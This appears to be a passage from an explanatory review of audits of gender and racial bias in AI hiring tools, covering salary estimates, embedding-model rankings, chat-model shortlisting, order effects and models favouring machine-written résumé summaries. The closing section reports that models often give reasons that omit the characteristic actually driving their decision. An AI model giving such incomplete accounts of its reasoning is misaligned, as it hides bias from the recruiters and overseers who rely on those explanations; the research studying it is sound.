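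Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation for every version. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure with no training in avoiding bias, and as a senior HR expert with fairness training and a standardised method.

Every model gave men a higher average salary estimate than women, in both roles and within all six groups. Depending on the model and role, the gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for women, or from $756 to $2,715 a year. It was not reliably smaller for the senior role. These estimates are weak evidence of whom the models would hire, since other audits have found that models often favour women when choosing between candidates.

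The same difference in descriptors between men and women appears in all six groups, so the groups are not independent confirmations. Some descriptors, such as "business leader", could also be relevant to pay. Keita and colleagues needed to separate the descriptors from the other cues to find out how much of the gap comes from gender alone.

They did this with 300 of the résumés, using the white and Black versions and four of the models. They added two crossed versions to the original men's and women's versions. One combined a man's name, honorific and pronouns with the women's descriptors, and the other combined a woman's with the men's. The design has the same structure as the table of invented scores, with the name line in place of stated gender. The next table gives the percentage by which each change raised the salary estimate.

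| Model | Recruiter: man's name line | Recruiter: men's descriptors | Senior expert: man's name line | Senior expert: men's descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | 1.03 | −0.19 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.45 | 1.51 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 0.47 | 2.85 |

For each model and role, the two effects add up to the full gap between the original versions. For example, DeepSeek's gap as a recruiter was 1.47 + 1.03 = 2.50%. The descriptors raised the estimate in all eight cases. The name line had a statistically significant effect only in the four cases with figures above 1%, where it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

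Three of the four models each estimated a higher salary, in at least one role, for a man than for a woman with the same record and descriptors. GPT-4o-mini showed no such effect, and comparing only its original versions would have overstated how much it responds to gender. All these models are older or smaller than the best available in late 2026.

### Repeated and added wording

Keita and colleagues used a dictionary to sort the adjectives in the recommendations into categories, including agency and warmth, and used warmth to measure communal language. In the full study, warmth adjectives made up a larger share of the adjectives in women's recommendations than in men's, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, and agency adjectives a smaller share, by 0.33 to 2.09 points. This pattern looks similar to the one in Wan and colleagues' reference letters.

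The crossed versions suggest that the descriptors mattered more than the name line. Across four models, two roles and two kinds of adjective, only one of 16 estimates of the name line's effect was significant. In that case, GPT-4o-mini as the senior expert used slightly fewer agency adjectives when the name line was a man's, which goes against the stereotype. Changing the descriptors had much larger effects. With Mistral as the recruiter, the men's descriptors lowered the share of warmth adjectives by 5.29 points.

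A model could produce this effect just by copying adjectives from the résumé, so Keita and colleagues removed the words inserted in either version of the résumé from both recommendations and measured again. Removing only the words inserted in each candidate's own résumé could have created a false gap. For example, "strong" was inserted only in the men's versions, and it made up about two thirds of all agency adjectives in the recommendations. If an unbiased model called both candidates "strong", the word would have been removed from the man's recommendation but kept in the woman's.

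When the models acted as recruiters, this reduced the warmth gap from 1.03–2.28 points to 0–1.26 points, and the agency gap from 0.85–2.09 points to 0.01–0.53 points. Most of the difference in wording had come from the words the researchers put into the résumés.

In the crossed experiment, removing adjectives copied from the résumé shrank Mistral's 5.29-point drop in warmth to 2.06 points, so about two fifths of the effect came from other adjectives. A résumé that called someone "empathetic" apparently led Mistral to add more warm words of its own. DeepSeek kept 70% of its warmth gap after the same removal in the full study, but in the crossed experiment neither the name line nor the descriptors had a significant effect on its warmth as a recruiter, so the source of that gap is uncertain.

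Differences between the jobs suggested to men and to women can also mislead. The lists for the two versions of a résumé shared few titles, but in a small test on eight résumés, GPT-4o-mini's top-five lists differed about as much when the researchers gave it the same prompt twice. The overlap, meaning the number of shared titles divided by the number of distinct titles in the two lists combined, was 0.52 for repeated prompts and 0.53 for men and women. In the full study, the first job suggested to men was more often managerial, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, but the men's descriptors included phrases such as "senior manager", which could account for that.

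### Different causes need different remedies

Hiding a candidate's name won't stop a model from repeating loaded wording in the résumé. According to Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, an analysis of 2,000 CVs found that women used more verbs that suggest low power, such as "assist" and "learn", than men in the same occupation. An employer could ask all applicants for the same specific information, such as the size of the teams they ran, and have the model write from those answers. Deleting words like "assisted" would be a poor remedy, since they may accurately describe what someone did.

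If a model adds wording because of a name or pronoun, the employer can remove those cues before giving the model the résumé, or choose a model that doesn't respond to them. Judging by the *PNAS* results, detailed facts should also help when a model drafts a résumé. They may help less with scores and salary estimates, since the models in that study still scored men and women differently when given those details.

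An ordinary paired-résumé test changes only the name, so a model that copies "empathetic" from one résumé and "decisive" from another would pass, even if recruiters then read warmer descriptions of women and more forceful ones of men. Comparing the recommendations that real men and women receive would detect this difference, but would wrongly attribute to the model wording that the applicants, or another model, had written.

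## Do embedding models rank the same résumé differently when the name changes?

Yes, the ranking often changes enough to decide who makes the shortlist. In an experiment on four commercial embedding models, nearly half of the résumés in the top five dropped out when researchers replaced the name with one from a different racial or gender group. Using another name from the same group had almost the same effect, so instability explains much of the change. Some models also show directional bias, though they don't all favour the same group.

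### How a name can change a résumé's rank

An embedding model splits a résumé into words and parts of words and computes a list of numbers for each one, which depends partly on the surrounding text. It then combines these lists into a single embedding, often by averaging them. A name at the top of the page affects the embedding by adding its own list and by slightly changing the lists for words such as "accountant" and "payroll".

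*What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same in slightly different words. In the third, Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. Thirteen of 14 embedding models rated the first story as more similar to the third, which shares the character's name, than to the second, which shares the plot. The second story's different wording probably contributed to this result.

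In a larger test, the researchers changed only the names of people and countries in film plot summaries. The average similarity between versions of the same summary was 0.78 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.89 with Google's Gemini (identical texts would score 1). Changing only people's names also changed the embeddings. The effect on a résumé is probably smaller, because a plot summary repeats its characters' names, while a résumé may give the applicant's name only once.

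Embeddings also contain a lot of information about gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, trained classifiers to predict an applicant's gender from a short biography's embedding and a few other facts from the CV. With nine embedding models, the classifiers were right 97% to 99.5% of the time, and 75% to 80% of the time when the biographies contained no names, pronouns or titles. But a model can encode gender without ranking men and women differently, because a name affects the ranking only if it moves the résumé's embedding closer to the job post's or further away.

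Even a small movement can matter. Suppose an employer interviews the three applicants whose résumés are most similar to the job post, and that changing Andrew Torres to Ana Torres lowers the similarity by 0.01:

| Résumé | Similarity if Torres is Andrew | Similarity if Torres is Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Candidate B | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Torres | 0.838 | 0.828 |
| Candidate C | 0.834 | 0.834 |
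| Candidate D | 0.831 | 0.831 |

Andrew ranks third and gets an interview, while Ana ranks fifth and doesn't. If candidates C and D had scored below 0.82, the same change would have made no difference, so the effect of a name depends on how close together the other applicants' scores are.

A change of 0.01 is not trivial on this scale. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that résumés from the same occupation as the job description were, on average, only 0.044 more similar to it than résumés from other occupations.

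### Wilson and Caliskan's 27 tests

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models built from Mistral-7B, a base model. Developers turn a base model into an embedding model by training it further on pairs of texts, so that the embeddings of matching texts move closer together and those of unrelated texts move apart. E5-Mistral and GritLM came directly from Mistral-7B, while SFR-Embedding-Mistral came from E5-Mistral. All three were among the best open embedding models in April 2024.

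The researchers used 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, designers, engineers and secondary school teachers. They made 80 versions of every résumé, each with a different first name and the surname Williams. They used 20 first names each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For accountants, this turned 133 résumés into 10,640 versions, which each model ranked against 99 job descriptions.

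For each job description, the researchers selected the 10% of résumé versions most similar to it. They then used a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with the counts expected by chance, to check whether one group appeared significantly more often. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. The table shows the published percentages converted into numbers of tests.

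| Groups compared | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Men and women | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The published figures for the last two entries in the first row are 8.6% and 6.3%, which don't correspond to whole numbers of tests. Each entry most likely represents two tests, because Black names were ahead only with E5-Mistral and in only two occupations.

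Black men's names fared worst. White men's names were ahead of them in every test, and Black women's names were ahead of them in two thirds of the tests. The disadvantage was therefore much larger for Black men than for Black women, which the average effect of race does not show.

The gender results are harder to reconcile. Women's names were ahead more often than men's when white and Black applicants were tested separately, but when the two races were combined, men's names were ahead in 14 tests and women's in three. This might be partly because each comparison drew its shortlists from a different pool of names, but the discrepancy makes the overall preference for men less convincing.

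The preferences didn't match the make-up of each occupation. For example, GritLM favoured women's names for engineering jobs, although women hold only about 15% of those jobs in the United States. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat white and male as the default across occupations, but this doesn't explain why women's names did at least as well as men's within each race.

### What the 85% and 11% figures count

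Wilson and Caliskan report in their abstract that the models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in 11.1%. Each case is a test of one model in one occupation. White-associated names were significantly more common in the shortlists in 23 of 27 tests, and female-associated names in three. The figures do not mean that the models selected 85% of white applicants, or that 85% of selected applicants were white.

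The 85.1% comes from comparing white and Black names and the 11.1% from comparing women's and men's, so the two figures aren't opposites. Where women's names weren't ahead, men's names were ahead in 14 tests, and the other 10 showed no significant difference.

The researchers' summary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, is easy to misread in the same way. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), they write that résumés with Black men's names were "selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with Black women's, and 0% of the time compared with white men's. The second figure means that Black men's names were not significantly ahead of white men's in any of the 27 tests. It does not mean that no Black man ever made a shortlist.

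As with the tests of summaries, the number of significant results doesn't measure the size of the difference. For accountants, the shortlists for 99 job descriptions contained about 105,000 selections. If the test treats each selection as a separate observation, a split of 50.3% to 49.7% would be statistically significant. With equal numbers of white and Black names in the pool, that split would mean selection rates of 10.06% and 9.94%, an impact ratio of 0.99. The real gaps may have been much larger, but they could have produced the same 85% figure.

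Those 105,000 selections also came from only 133 résumés and 80 names, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the certainty of the result. The 27 tests aren't independent either, because they all used the same names and all three models came from Mistral-7B.

### Name frequency and résumé length

The racial result reversed when Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about as common as the Black names. Black names were then ahead in 14 of the 27 tests and white names in six. In the main experiment, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in Dolma, a large public collection of text. Wilson and Caliskan chose that ratio to match the relative sizes of the white and Black populations of the United States.

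If white applicants tend to have more common names, the first version is closer to what applicants experience. The second is meant to separate race from how familiar a name is, and its results suggest that much of the apparent preference for white names was a preference for common ones.

But the less common white names in the second version included Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which may suggest an older applicant, so the comparison could partly measure age bias. Word counts are also an imprecise measure of how common a name is, because some names are also other words. The most frequent name on the main list of white women's names was May, which is also a month and a verb, and the Black women's list included Kenya, which is also a country.

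Shortening the résumés also changed the results. When the researchers cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, the number of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 17 to 23. The increase came entirely from tests that favoured women's names, which rose from three to nine. White names were ahead in 17 tests, down from 23, and Black names were ahead in nine. A name can have more influence in a short text because it makes up a larger share of it, but shortening a résumé can also change which group benefits. An audit of full résumés may therefore not apply to a system that searches short profiles.

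### Two ways to measure bias in a ranking

Seshadri and colleagues, whose tests of summaries found few differences by gender and somewhat more by race, also tested four commercial embedding models. Two came from OpenAI (text-embedding-3-large and its smaller version), one from Cohere (embed-english-v3.0), where two of the researchers worked, and one from Mistral (mistral-embed). For each of their two résumé collections, one invented and one public, they used 77 LinkedIn job posts, seven for each of 11 occupations. The results below are for the invented résumés unless stated otherwise.

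Their first measure is unequal composition, which they call non-uniformity and adopted from Wilson and Caliskan. The model ranks versions of every résumé for all four groups together, and a chi-square test checks whether the groups are equally common near the top:

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Suppose the top 100 résumés include 30 with white men's names, 24 each with white women's and Black women's names, and 22 with Black men's names. An equal split would give each group 25, so:

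χ² = (25 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 25 = 1.44

With four groups, χ² must exceed 7.81 to be significant, so this difference could easily be due to chance. If a researcher pooled results from seven job posts with these same percentages, every count would be seven times as large. χ² would also rise sevenfold, to 10.08, making the result significant even though the difference between the groups hadn't changed.

In the experiment, an average of 3.7% of individual job posts had an unequal composition across the models, but the figure rose to 30.7% after pooling by occupation. Cohere's model had the highest figures, at 6.9% and 45.5%. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the measure becoming more sensitive. Both figures are correct, but an audit that reports only one can make the same model look almost fair or badly biased.

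The second measure, exclusion, follows individual résumés. It takes the top n résumés for a job, changes the name on each, and calculates the share that no longer rank in the top n:

exclusion = top n résumés that drop out / n

If two of the top five drop out, exclusion is 40%. Across the four models, exclusion from the top five averaged 45.75%. It was lower for longer shortlists, but still above 12% for every model with a shortlist of 100. Averaged over models and shortlist lengths, exclusion was 31.8% for changes of gender and 31.7% for changes of race. The rates for the public résumés were lower, at about 25%. The researchers suggest that the invented résumés were more alike because they were mostly for technology jobs. This fits the example of Ana Torres, since a small change in similarity moves a résumé further in the ranking when its rivals have close scores.

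A longer shortlist therefore lowers exclusion, because fewer of the selected résumés are near the cutoff, but makes unequal composition easier to detect, because there are more selections to count.

Which model is fairest also depends on the measure. Cohere's model had the lowest exclusion and the most unequal composition. OpenAI's smaller model had the least unequal composition, but the two OpenAI models had the highest exclusion. These results are compatible because instability and directional bias can occur separately.

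The favoured group differed between models. In the top 10% of résumés ranked by Cohere's model, white women were the largest group for 48% of job posts and Black men for 4%. In Mistral's top 10%, white men were the largest group for 73% of job posts and white women for 5%. An employer that switched from Cohere to Mistral could turn an advantage for white women into a disadvantage. The largest group may be ahead by only a few résumés, so these percentages measure how consistent the preference was but not how strong.

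### Is the problem demographic bias or general fragility?

Exclusion alone can't show that a model discriminates. It counts the résumés that drop out of the shortlist but not those that replace them, so any edit that shifts scores at random will produce some exclusion. Rerunning the model helps to separate bias from instability in written summaries, but it is little use here because an embedding model normally produces the same numbers for the same text. Seshadri and colleagues therefore made three kinds of changes that shouldn't affect anyone's suitability.

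In the first, they replaced each name with one from the same group that was about as common, such as one white woman's name with another. Exclusion was very similar to what they had found when the new name came from a different group. In the second, they imitated typing errors by replacing ten random characters with characters from neighbouring keys. In the third, they replaced every line break with a space.

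Typing errors and missing line breaks generally excluded fewer résumés than name changes did, but still a surprising number. Most models were more sensitive to missing line breaks than to typing errors. When line breaks were removed, 72.8% of the résumés in Mistral's top five dropped out, far more than when the name was changed. Across all models and shortlist lengths, the exclusion rate from missing line breaks averaged 28.0% for the invented résumés and 15.4% for the public ones, which had less formatting to lose.

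*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) found something similar in ColBERTv2, a search model that compares a query with a document word by word instead of giving each document a single embedding. The documents were short professional profiles, and the queries asked for an experienced doctor, engineer and so on. The table shows the average change in score as a percentage of the score.

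| Change to the profile | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| A name to an invented word, such as "Zephyrox" | 13.7% |
| A name to one associated with another race | 11.4% |
| One university to another | 4.7% |
| One adjective to another | 3.4% |
| "Ten" to another number | 1.5% |

Changing the name affected the score much more than changing the number in a phrase such as "ten years of experience", which is worrying in a tool for finding experienced people. But a meaningless word had at least as large an effect, so a large change doesn't show that the model is responding to race. These percentages would probably be lower for a full résumé, because the name was a large part of each short profile. Kong also used only five pairs of words for each kind of change and ran the model in a non-standard way.

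Seshadri and colleagues conclude that unfairness in these models may come partly from a general lack of robustness, not only from learned bias. Their control, which swapped names within the same group, strongly supports this. A white woman whose name changed from Emily to Claire would have faced a similar risk, so the 45.75% figure is not a rate of racial or gender discrimination.

However, fragility doesn't explain why the direction of the name change mattered. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed 63.3% of résumés out of the top five, compared with 27.9% when a woman's name was changed to a man's. If the model were unstable but unbiased, the two figures should be about equal. Averaging them gives 46%, which hides the bias.

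The other three models instead favoured women's names, since résumés were more likely to drop out when a woman's name was changed to a man's than the reverse. Résumés were also more likely to drop out when a white name was changed to a Black one than the reverse. This pattern, along with the differences in composition, is the study's best evidence of directional bias.

Adding clubs, awards and volunteering chosen to match the applicant's racial group widened the racial difference. These additions raised exclusion by a further 16.4 percentage points when the applicant changed from white to Black, but by only 2.9 points in the other direction. This is weaker evidence about race itself, because the added activities may also have differed in how closely they matched the job.

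Directional bias doesn't prove that a model has learned a stereotype about the group. Names that suggest different groups also differ in spelling and in how common they are. Kong tried to predict how each name would affect part of the score, using only the results for other names. The race and gender a name suggests explained about 11% of the variation, and its letters and letter combinations explained about 13%. Because spelling and group are correlated, these results can't show which one the model responds to.

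Seshadri and colleagues argue that fragility doesn't reduce the discriminatory impact. This is right when one group loses more often than another, whatever the cause, but less clear when changes go equally in both directions. A model that reacts to missing line breaks treats applicants arbitrarily, but it disadvantages a group only if its members are more likely to submit résumés without line breaks.

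### Evidence from newer models

There is less evidence about embedding models released since 2024. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, August 2026), employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup and a colleague audited a ranking system based on EmbeddingGemma, a small Google model from 2025. They ranked 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs, then made nine other versions of each candidate by changing several identity cues at once, including gender, age, languages and disability.

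The average similarity score rose by only 0.0013 to 0.0074, depending on the version, but candidates moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places. Between 8% and 16% of the top ten dropped out. This is much less than in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, even though more cues changed. This may be because a language model first converted each résumé into a list of fields such as role, skills and education, which may have removed many of the cues.

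The audit can't show whether the system favours a group, because it ranked each version only against candidates with the same identity cues. If a model lowered every disabled candidate's score by the same amount, their order would stay the same and the ranking measures wouldn't detect the change. Yashwant and colleagues also reported an impact ratio of at least 0.84 for every version, but they calculated it from the share of candidates who stayed in the top ten. That ratio measures stability, so it can't be compared with one based on groups' selection rates. The audit was a single run, intended to illustrate the method, and didn't include a harmless edit for comparison.

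In November 2026, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues at Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers, published a larger benchmark in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. It contains 4,019 invented profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. For 669 of them, the researchers made a second version that differed only in words that indicate gender, such as pronouns and job titles (a web developer in French is a "développeur" or a "développeuse"). The benchmark varies gendered words rather than names, so it tests a cue that would remain if an employer removed the name.

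The researchers found disparities between the masculine and feminine versions in languages with grammatical gender. Larger models weren't consistently fairer, and models of similar size could differ markedly. Models that matched freelancers to projects better weren't necessarily more biased. An employer therefore can't infer how a model will treat gender from its size or accuracy, and has to test the model in the languages applicants use.

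## Which candidates do chat models favour when they score or choose?

Most chat models released since 2024 slightly favour women over men with the same résumé, and many slightly favour Black applicants over white ones. The gaps are usually a few percentage points or less, and the same model can favour men in one task and women in another. Models also tend to choose whichever candidate the prompt lists first, and they strongly favour summaries written by a model over those written by a person. These effects can be larger than the gender and race gaps.

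A chat model is a post-trained model that replies in text. Unlike an embedding model, it can answer yes or no about an applicant, give a score, or choose between two people.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan adapted Kline and colleagues' experiment on large employers, with language models making the decisions. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The researchers prompted the model to act as an HR manager, consider one applicant, and answer only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

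This gave 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models. A pair is evidence of bias only if its two applicants get different answers. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, split 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 of them and only the Black applicant in 443, so the callback gap was:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, the split decisions should divide about evenly, with roughly 698 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even division:

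χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. After a correction for the number of models, seven favoured Black names and six showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that favoured men. Of the 12 later models tested for gender, nine favoured women and three showed no significant gap.

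The table covers eight of the models. A negative gap means Black applicants or women were ahead, and "n.s." means the gap was not significant after the correction.

| Model | Applicants accepted (race test) | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) | Black–white pairs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 2.12 | 1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
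| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 (n.s.) | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

Names can affect many of a model's answers even when the racial gap is small. GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, but it gave different answers in 11.7% of pairs, about twice as many as GPT-3.5. These splits went almost equally in both directions, so they show instability rather than directional bias. Gemma 4 split only 2.3% of pairs, but it did show directional bias, because nearly two thirds of those splits favoured the Black applicant. Gao and colleagues did not compare two names from the same group, so some of the splits may have nothing to do with race.

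It is also unclear why GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, when the prompt was the same. Something else about the two runs may have differed.

Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias reversed direction between 2023 models and later ones. The results for the later models are fairly convincing, since those models come from eight developers. But GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023, so the experiment can't show what was typical of that year. The later models are mostly smaller and cheaper ones, and the newest dates from April 2026, so the results may not apply to the strongest models available in late 2026.

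### The same model in three experiments

Two other teams found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had it score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. Gaebler and colleagues, who studied applicants for teaching jobs in Texas, had it rate eight versions of each real application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. The table compares the two teams' results for GPT-3.5.

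| | Gao and colleagues | An and colleagues | Gaebler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Yes or no | Score from 0 to 100 | Rating from 1 to 5, after a written summary |
| Material | Short invented profile | Invented résumé | Real résumé and interview transcript |
| Women compared with men | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Black compared with white applicants | Lower | Higher for women, lower for men | Higher |

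Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023, and found that models generally rated women moderately higher than men, so this preference was not new in 2024. The difference between the studies must come at least partly from the task, the material or the version of GPT-3.5, of which OpenAI released several. All of these changed together, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

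Averages by race can hide opposite gaps among men and women. In An and colleagues' results, Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Averaged over both sexes, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, because Black women's advantage over white women offset most of Black men's disadvantage. Gao and colleagues' racial gaps combine men and women, so they could hide the same pattern.

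A difference of 0.30 on a 100-point scale can affect who passes, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. To lower the average by 0.30, about 6% of Black men's résumés would have to drop by five points, and some of those would fall below a pass mark. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, a Black man was 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than a comparable white man, while a Black woman was 1.7 points more likely.

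The published version of the study covers five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower ones, according to the researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

Changing the prompt affected the results less than changing the experiment did. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 reword their instructions four times by translating them into another language and back. In other versions, they left out the interview, dropped the request for a summary, or replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 favoured women and applicants from racial minorities in every version. An and colleagues' results also changed little when they added a full job advertisement to their prompt.

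Context sometimes mattered even when nobody intended it as a cue. In An and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 favoured women more and penalised Black men less when applicants came from California or New York than when they came from Florida, Georgia or Texas. The researchers call this only suggestive because the sample contained just five states.

The effect of a name can also depend on the résumé it appears on. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with the same résumés without a name. A version of Gemini gave an unqualified applicant a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none. A version of Claude gave two well-qualified applicants higher scores with names from all three groups than with none. A test that compares only named applicants would miss this, because adding a name can raise or lower the scores for all three groups together.

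Which candidates a model favours also depends on the kind of judgement it makes. The models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for men, so an employer that uses one model to shortlist candidates and set salaries could shortlist more women and still offer them less than men.

### Scoring one candidate or choosing between two

Gender gaps are much clearer when a model chooses between two candidates than when it scores them one at a time. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested both methods with 22 models and the same CVs. Language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. To test choices, Rozado put a man's name on one CV and a woman's on another, asked each model which candidate was better qualified, then swapped the names and asked again.

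The 22 models chose women 56.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a fair model, and every model showed a significant preference for women. The figure rose to 58.9% when the CVs also stated the candidate's gender. When the models instead rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and no single model showed a significant difference.

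These results are compatible because a comparison can turn a tiny difference into a consistent preference, particularly when the candidates are almost equal. Suppose a model's judgement is 8.1 for Ana Torres and 8.0 for Andrew, who has the same CV. Both score 8 if the model gives whole numbers, but it may pick Ana every time if it has to choose. Rozado's CVs were closely matched, so the gap would probably be smaller among candidates with very different records.

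Women were ahead in every occupation, though the difference was not significant for carpenters. Their advantage tended to be larger in occupations that employed more women (correlation 0.48). The *PNAS* study of models that write and score résumés found a similar pattern, except that women scored below men in the most male-dominated jobs.

The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for whoever came first. Converted to odds, coming first was worth 63.5 / 36.5 = 1.74 and being a woman 56.9 / 43.1 = 1.32. If the two effects combine by multiplying the odds, then for Ana and Andrew with equal CVs:

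- Ana listed first: 1.32 × 1.74 = 2.30, so the model chooses her 70% of the time
- Ana listed second: 1.32 / 1.74 = 0.76, so it chooses her 43% of the time

Andrew would therefore usually win if the prompt listed him first. Even with neutral labels, the models chose "Candidate A" over "Candidate B" 52.3% of the time. An employer can find unstable choices by asking about each pair in both orders, and can treat a changed answer as a tie. This will stop the order from deciding the result, but it won't remove a preference for one gender.

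### A preference for summaries written by models

Chat models also respond to who wrote the text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used. They removed the short professional summary at the top of each and had nine models each write a replacement from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, the applicant's and its own.

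The researchers measure self-preference as the rate at which a model chooses its own summary minus the rate at which it chooses the applicant's. GPT-4o's score of 82%, adjusted for length, tone, vocabulary and similar features, means that it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the applicant's about 9%. The five largest models scored between 67% and 82%, while Mistral 7B scored 28% and the smallest Llama model showed no preference for its own work.

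A model may choose its own summary because it is better written, and adjusting for features such as length can't fully rule this out. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked 18 people to judge samples of the summaries. Three models, including GPT-4o, tended to choose their own summary even when people preferred the applicant's. This is better evidence of bias, but each person judged only 30 pairs.

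Most of this effect seems to be a preference for text written by large models in general, so "self-preference" may not be the best name for it. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. After adjustment, DeepSeek preferred its own summaries to those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 by only 12 and 15.5 points, compared with 72 points over those written by people.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupational categories. Each pool contained two résumés from each of five people, one with the original summary and one with a summary written by the model doing the screening. The model picked and ranked four finalists, so an unbiased model would pick two résumés of each kind on average. Candidates who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, and the advantage was largest in business fields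 such as sales and accounting.

It isn't entirely clear whether these percentages are differences between two shares, like the study's other measures, or relative increases. If they are differences, 60% means that model-written résumés took 3.2 of the four places; if they are relative increases, it means about 2.5. The advantage would disappear if every applicant used the same model. Xu and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 45% of job seekers had used generative AI on their résumés. If some groups use it less, the preference for model-written résumés could become a source of group bias, but the researchers did not test that.

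Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's figure from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced the figures further, to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama 3.3.

The vote is less impressive than it looks, because coin tosses would achieve much of the reduction. If GPT-4o votes for its own summary 91% of the time and two other voters choose at random, its summary wins when at least one of them agrees:

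0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.705

The gap between the selection rates would then be 70.5 − 29.5 = 41 points, half the original figure. Random votes would also make the system less sensitive to real differences between candidates, so an employer should check that the panel still picks the stronger candidate.

### What a model's reasoning leaves out

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that models often don't mention the characteristic that changed their decision, so a recruiter may not catch bias by reading a model's reasoning.

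In their method, a language model reads a sample of résumés and proposes characteristics that might affect the decision, so researchers don't have to guess the biases in advance. For each characteristic, the model then writes two versions of many résumés, one with the characteristic added and one with it removed. The researchers compare the decisions on the two versions using McNemar's test. In the pairs where the decision changed, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the characteristic. If it does in no more than 30% of those pairs, the researchers count the characteristic as an unmentioned bias.

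Researchers tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Five models had an unmentioned bias towards women, and five had one towards applicants with Black-sounding names. These biases were usually 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. In earlier manual tests on the same résumés, Karvonen and Marks found larger gender and racial effects.

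In the same study's loan task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications with identical finances, one of which also mentioned the applicant's religion. It called the debt too high in one case and acceptable in the other. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and either would seem reasonable on its own.

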